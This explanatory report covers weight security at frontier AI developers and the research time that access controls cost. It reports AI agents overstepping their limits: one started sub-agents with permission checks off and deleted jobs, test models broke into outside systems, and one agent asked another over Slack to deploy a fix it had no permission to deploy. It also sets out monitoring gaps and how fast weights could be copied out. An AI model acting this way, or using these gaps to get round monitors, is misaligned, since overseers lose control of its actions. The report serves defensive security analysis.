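In February 2026, Anthropic published a list of candidate security projects, which is preserved in its *Previous goals*. One was a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through an interface and never handle the raw weights. Another was continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. Both would have brought the company closer to RAND's SL3, but neither was among the two projects it began in April.

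One of the two Anthropic chose was a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May it postponed the deadline to work on more immediate improvements, and said it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

By 19 October Anthropic was more optimistic. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap reports that the company had built the prototype, begun to put some of the necessary controls into normal use, and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little on the matching physical security, although an isolated network depends on guarded rooms to keep people from connecting things to it.

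The roadmap also sets a target of 1 July 2027 for completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic recently added the physical security of data centres to that work and will grade its own progress.

### Agents and contractors at Anthropic

According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Such an incident would be worrying at any company that lets agents use employees' access.

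Anthropic was neither logging nor automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI, so staff found out only when the jobs disappeared. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on. If the agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, staff might not have noticed.

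Anthropic used one monitor to check all responses from its most common agent tools, but sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models could use tools. If requests are sampled independently at that rate and an agent misuses its access in 100 of them, the chance of checking at least one of those 100 is about 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

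This is one of the few areas with a published outside test. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

In another incident, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to steal a key for using Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the access, and they did not reach any weights. If the key had expired every day, they would have had to steal a new one daily to keep using the model.

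On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests. A misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic believes its internal security did not contribute, because the models did not have to break out of anything.

Anthropic took a long time to notice that models had unintended access. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this happened 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found the problem only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Partly for this reason, thezvi was not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. Anthropic acknowledges that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

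### Staff warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about who can open its weights, and some of what is known publicly comes from former employees. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

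Their main example was OpenAI's code. The company kept most of it in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search that much material. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used commercial services.

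OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and not its model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

The two versions are compatible, because OpenAI's reply concerns weights and its most sensitive projects, while the staff were worried mainly about research methods. The code may also show an intruder which programs and user accounts handle the weights, even if it contains no weights itself. No outside audit has established how much the repository revealed, and both the company and its former employees have reasons to describe events in their own favor.

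OpenAI seems to have changed its priorities. According to one of the people, in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 150 product engineers without knowing how many engineers OpenAI reassigned or what share of Anthropic's product engineers the 150 represent.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and they do not involve model weights.

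If they are true, privileged access tiers and administrative workstations would not have prevented the recording, because the engineer needed only ordinary access to the building. The AI tool is a more familiar problem, because a tool that searches every document an employee is allowed to read can find material in documents the employee has never opened.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company responded by quarantining the weights of the model mainly responsible and adding further controls, not described there, on access to weights in general. It also reduced standing privileges in the research environment and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. New network controls should prevent an intruder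 who takes over a single workload from using it alone to reach the internet or other internal networks.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above learn by trial and error in training or use tools in tests. For its stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. Simple detectors check each piece of text a model generates and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

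OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The whole process could take an hour. At one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy 450 gigabytes in that time, almost half of a one-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data is needed as well as the alerts.

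OpenAI has also written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. One of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled an early stage of the incident in July did not know how significant those signs were.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into another company's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight, so testing it on the same incident cannot show how well it would work on a different one.

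Outsiders examined this incident more closely than most others. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of events, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the models' behaviour. Neither effort included an audit of how well OpenAI now protects its weights.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google has described its safe proxies, approvals and temporary group memberships in more technical detail than Anthropic or OpenAI has given for comparable tools. These descriptions cover the systems that run Google's products in general, so they are good evidence that Google can build such controls at a large scale but weaker evidence about who can read the weights of Gemini, its main AI model.

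Meta had an incident much like Anthropic's. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system. An independent testing company had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. The incident shows that Meta, too, depended on a supplier to contain a model, but it is not evidence about access to Meta's weights.

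The only evidence on xAI is indirect. Thezvi recalls Elon Musk, who runs the company, saying that it had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. Shared responsibility would be a poor way to run Tier 0, but Musk was not talking about protecting weights, and xAI could still have a good security team.

Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, such as GLM 5.3, which ai.rud.is considers as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Published weights no longer need protection from theft, but their developers still have reason to protect unreleased models and training methods, and to stop intruders from tampering with a model before its release.

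### What security level have developers reached?

In May 2025, Thiergart, who works with the industry on this problem, informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, but did not name companies or give evidence for each. In August 2026, Anthropic stated that no frontier developer could withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, which suggests that none had securely reached SL4 by then. Anthropic is credible about its own weaknesses, since admitting them does not help it commercially, but it knows much less about its competitors.

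A comparison with RAND's measures gives a rough check on Anthropic, the developer that has disclosed the most.

| RAND's measure at SL3 | Anthropic's closest disclosure |
|---|---|
| No permanent access to weights | Approved access times out; fewer accounts have standing access to weight systems, but the number left is not public |
| Direct work on weights only on an isolated network | Prototype built; isolated inference planned as of October 2026 |
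| Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Extra reviews for some changes |
| Staff screening every six months | Trial of continuous vetting considered in February 2026 but not chosen |
| Machines not shared with the cloud provider's other customers | Partners must keep systems logically separate, which can still mean shared hardware |
| Protection against dishonest employees | Promised only for those who cannot get access to systems that process weights |

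On this evidence, Anthropic had some of the SL3 measures by late 2026 but had not shown that it had all of them. It may keep others secret because a full list would help intruders. OpenAI has disclosed too little about access to its weights for a similar comparison. Its statement that it protects itself against states describes an aim, from which outsiders cannot infer a security level.

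## How much research time do the controls cost?

Requesting access and waiting for approval would probably take a few percent of researchers' time, or less than 1% if most of their work runs as pre-approved jobs, which are programs the company has checked in advance and researchers can run without asking again. Researchers could lose more time from being unable to code interactively than from approvals. These are estimates, because no organisation appears to have published how much time its staff lose to dedicated workstations or just-in-time access. The best measurements come from studies of how ordinary office workers cope with logins.

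### Approvals for 200 researchers

Suppose a company has 200 researchers who each elevate their access twice a day. Each elevation takes six minutes of the researcher's time, mostly waiting, and two minutes of a colleague's time to approve it. The company loses 200 × 2 × 8 = 3,200 minutes, or about 53 hours a day. Its researchers work 1,600 hours a day in total, so the loss is 3.3%, equal to the working time of six or seven researchers. If pre-approved jobs replace 80% of the elevations, the loss falls to about 11 hours a day, or 0.7%.

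If each person elevates n times a day and each elevation takes m minutes in total, the share of an eight-hour day lost is nm/480, regardless of the number of researchers. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Working time lost |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Six elevations a day instead of two | 10% |
| 30 minutes per elevation instead of eight | 12.5% |
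| Researchers do other useful work while they wait | 0.8% |
| The interruption costs both people another five minutes | 7.5% |
| Pre-approved jobs replace half of the elevations | 1.7% |
| Pre-approved jobs replace 80% of the elevations | 0.7% |
| Pre-approved jobs replace 80%, and interruption costs five minutes each | 1.5% |

The result depends mostly on how often people have to request access and how quickly someone answers. Eight minutes is optimistic unless an approver is always available. The company could employ full-time approvers, but 400 requests a day at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours of work. That adds up to 100,000 requests over 250 working days, too many for anyone to read carefully. Pre-approved jobs would cut that to 20,000, which should save time and make the remaining approvals safer.

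The five minutes for interruption is a guess based on research into task switching. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that switching tasks harms concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. If someone works 20% less effectively for 25 minutes, they lose five minutes. The approver loses five minutes too, which raises the total time lost per elevation from eight minutes to 18. The 0.8% in the table also looks too optimistic, since a researcher who does something else while waiting has to switch tasks twice.

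Pre-approved jobs also take some time. If a researcher spends one minute filling in the settings for each job, the total loss in the 80% case rises from 0.7% to 1%.

### Costs outside the calculation

The time lost to switching machines depends more on where the second machine is than on how fast the login is. Sasse and colleagues estimate that logging in with a username and a password that meets company rules takes about 10 seconds. If both machines are on the same desk, ten switches a day would take less than two minutes, or 0.35% of an eight-hour day. If the second machine is in a guarded room five minutes' walk away, two round trips take 20 minutes, or 4.2%.

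Losing interactive debugging probably slows the researchers it affects more than any other effect of the controls. Someone who tries a new idea every 20 minutes gets through 24 in a day. If testing and signing the code add 40 minutes to each attempt, the number falls to eight. The researcher can do other work in the meantime, so the loss is smaller than two-thirds. But if 20 of the 200 researchers did lose two-thirds of their output, the company would lose 6.7% of its research time, twice as much as it loses to all the approvals.

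Somebody also has to build the request system, write the pre-approved jobs and support the workstations. Ten engineers would equal 5% of the research staff. Microsoft ended its red forest partly because a second forest was expensive to run, and OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Staffing this work reduces research time only if the engineers would otherwise have helped researchers, which seems likely at a company short of good engineers.

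Some researchers may leave for a less restrictive employer. If two more leave each year because of the controls, and the company loses six months of work each time, its research time falls by another 0.5%. There seem to be no data on how many would leave. Those who leave take their knowledge of training methods with them, so strict protection of the weights could make the methods slightly less secure.

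### What studies of office workers found

Sasse and colleagues asked 23 employees of a US government organisation, including 16 researchers, to record every login for a day, then interviewed 22 of them. The employees logged in 23 times on average, and 9.1% of the logins went wrong, most often because of a mistyped password. At 10 seconds each, the logins took less than four minutes, or 0.8% of an eight-hour day.

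Avoiding logins probably set the employees' work back more than logging in did. They saved up tasks that needed the same system, which kept colleagues waiting. Some refused a work laptop because its encrypted disk required a second login, so nobody could reach them on business trips. One said that ideas they had at home usually waited until the next day. Others had not pursued innovative ideas at all because of "the battle with security", a loss that an estimate in minutes leaves out.

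Several participants had logged in fewer times than they expected. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offers an explanation for why such impressions matter, based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort and benefit to themselves against what they thought the organisation would gain or lose. Beautement and colleagues argue that a company should therefore treat its employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget, because that willingness can cap how effective any security measure is.

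*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide presentation on this research, adds that perceived effort matters more than measured effort and accumulates over many small tasks. Trivial prompts therefore use up effort that staff would otherwise be willing to put into the controls that protect the weights. RAND's SL2 measures, for example, suggest a hardware key for sensitive work after a gap as short as 60 seconds. Touching a key takes only a moment, but staff in the diary study were annoyed by a screen that locked after 15 minutes, and some kept moving the mouse to keep it from locking.

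People who run out of patience with official security rules may still try to work securely. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) drew on 118 interviews at a multinational company and found that employees who could not follow the official rules often made up their own. An AI researcher might make the kind of untracked copy of the weights that RAND warned about, protect it with a strong password, and feel they had acted responsibly.

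Failed logins add to the frustration. *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, another diary study, found that between 3% and 12% of legitimate attempts failed across many methods. At those rates, 400 elevations a day would produce between 12 and 48 failures. This estimate is rough because the study included everyday objects such as car keys.

All of these studies rely on interviews or self-reports, and the volunteers for the login diary may already have disliked logging in. Hardware keys and single sign-on have since removed some of the password problems. The studies are better evidence about how people react to friction than about how many minutes an AI developer would lose.

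Evidence from companies that have deployed such controls is thinner. Microsoft and Google both described friction with separate workstations but did not say how many hours staff lost to it. The nearest evidence from an AI developer comes from Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, who in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* calls the company's move from coding on laptops to remote virtual machines "relatively painless". The remote machines let the company restrict where AI agents can send data. But engineers who connect to them from an everyday laptop give up much less than they would with a second computer, and that arrangement has the same weakness as a jump server.

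### Would a competing developer accept the delay?

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition rules out slowing down for security. In a post quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote of AI leaders that "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even from America's greatest adversaries. DePue worked at only one of these companies, but developers do have an incentive to put speed first, because a developer bears all the losses from its own delay, while much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on other people.

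If progress slows in proportion to lost research time, a 3.3% loss means a delay of about 12 days a year, and a 0.7% loss means two or three. A leading developer could probably tolerate either. DePue's argument is stronger when applied to isolated networks and weight enclaves, which may change how researchers work all day.

Anthropic has since accepted a longer delay. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. At least one AI leader has therefore given up speed for security.

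It is only a partial one, because the six weeks were for safety work as well as security, and Anthropic still says it cannot commit to SL4 on its own. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but the essay also proposes legislation to slow the whole frontier. If every developer had to accept similar delays, each would lose much less to its rivals, so DePue's objection would be weaker than if the delays were voluntary.

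The SL5 Task Force thinks that developers can lose less research time by starting early. Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, without slowing its innovation. Their first draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to put in place, such as guarded buildings and security features in AI chips. A developer could prepare these while its researchers carry on as before, and adopt the strictest working rules only when it needs them.

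This is plausible for buildings and chips. It is less convincing for daily research, because nobody has shown that a frontier developer can work at full speed inside enclaves, and the draft itself says that training across several sites may not be feasible. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which suggests the companies take the idea seriously, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

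DePue and the task force could both be right, since DePue predicts what leaders will choose and the task force describes what they could do. Whether developers fund the slow preparations now is a fair test of their intentions. Anthropic's record so far is mixed, since it postponed its prototype of an isolated research environment in May 2026 but had built it by October.

Some security practitioners expect companies to reject the strictest measures, especially complete isolation, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. They think security strong enough to stop a determined state would nearly halt a developer's work and let a rival without it take the lead. They base this prediction on experience in other high-security work, not on data about AI companies. A useful check on any substitute is whether it keeps the property that made the original measure effective. For example,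 a network with an exception for one popular code-hosting service is still connected to the internet, so it is not isolated.

### Using AI to review code

Anthropic has published the most about using AI to save reviewers' time. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that human review had become a bottleneck, with many changes getting only a quick look. The company began running a team of AI reviewers on nearly every change. A year earlier, it had claimed that the review rules it introduced with ASL-3, which used Claude for routine changes, did not significantly slow its engineers, but it gave no figures.

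An AI review takes about 20 minutes on average, according to InfoQ (2026). The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. The AI reviews found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those shorter than 50. Anthropic's released product did not approve changes by itself.

Automation goes further inside Anthropic. Clinton writes that Claude produces about 80% of the code the company merges, and that human review is reserved for regulated or truly critical code. People check a sample of the automated approvals, paying more attention to risky ones. Teams can also approve their own launches if Claude rates the risk as low enough. Together with the rest of that system, this saved the application security team most of its time. A new AI reviewer can only comment at first, and staff test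 whether it catches malicious changes before giving it more authority.

Twenty minutes is longer than the eight minutes in the worked example, so an AI reviewer would not necessarily shorten a researcher's wait. It would mainly save the approver time and an interruption. In the example, removing the approver's two minutes would cut the loss from 3.3% to 2.5% if the wait stayed the same.

The published results provide little evidence of how well review would catch sabotage. The figure of under 1% measures false alarms, not the problems that the reviewers missed. Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude. Those bugs were honest mistakes, and sabotage could be harder to catch because an intruder can keep rewriting a change until it looks harmless.

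Anthropic uses several reviewers with narrow tasks, and Clinton says they do not share blind spots. That may be too optimistic if they all run on the same model. Three reviewers that each miss 10% of malicious changes would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same changes.

Checking a sample of approvals afterwards works well for bugs that engineers can fix, but badly for a program that reads model weights, because an intruder may have copied the weights before a person looks at the change. Clinton says entire codebases at Anthropic still need strict human approval, but does not say which ones. For code that can reach weights, it seems safer to add AI review to the two human approvals than to let it replace one of them.

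Clinton also describes an AI agent that could diagnose faults but had no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent over Slack to deploy the fix. Human review caught this. If the company had automated that review to save time, only another model could have stopped it. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach.

### Longer sessions and pre-approved jobs

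Longer sessions save time because researchers request access less often. If each researcher elevated once a day for eight hours, instead of twice a day for an hour, the research time lost would halve to 1.7%. But each account would have high privilege for 40 of the week's 168 hours instead of 10. A thief who tried a stolen credential at a random moment would have a 24% chance of finding the privilege active, up from 6%.

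Long sessions therefore suit roles with no control path to the weights, such as those for experiments on less sensitive models.

Giving researchers a model's outputs instead of its weights is the most promising way to save time, because it removes privileged access as well as delay. The main risk is that the combined outputs could reveal the weights. In the example, researchers would run 320 pre-approved jobs a day. If each job could release 400 megabytes, the limit in Lena's experiment, the total would be 128 gigabytes a day, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in eight days.

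A limit of one megabit per second at the enclave's edge would prevent this, but it would let only 10.8 gigabytes out each day, or about 34 megabytes per job. Lena's 328 megabytes of activations would use the share of nearly ten jobs. Researchers with large results might have to wait in a queue, so a company that uses pre-approved jobs to reduce delays should count that waiting time too.
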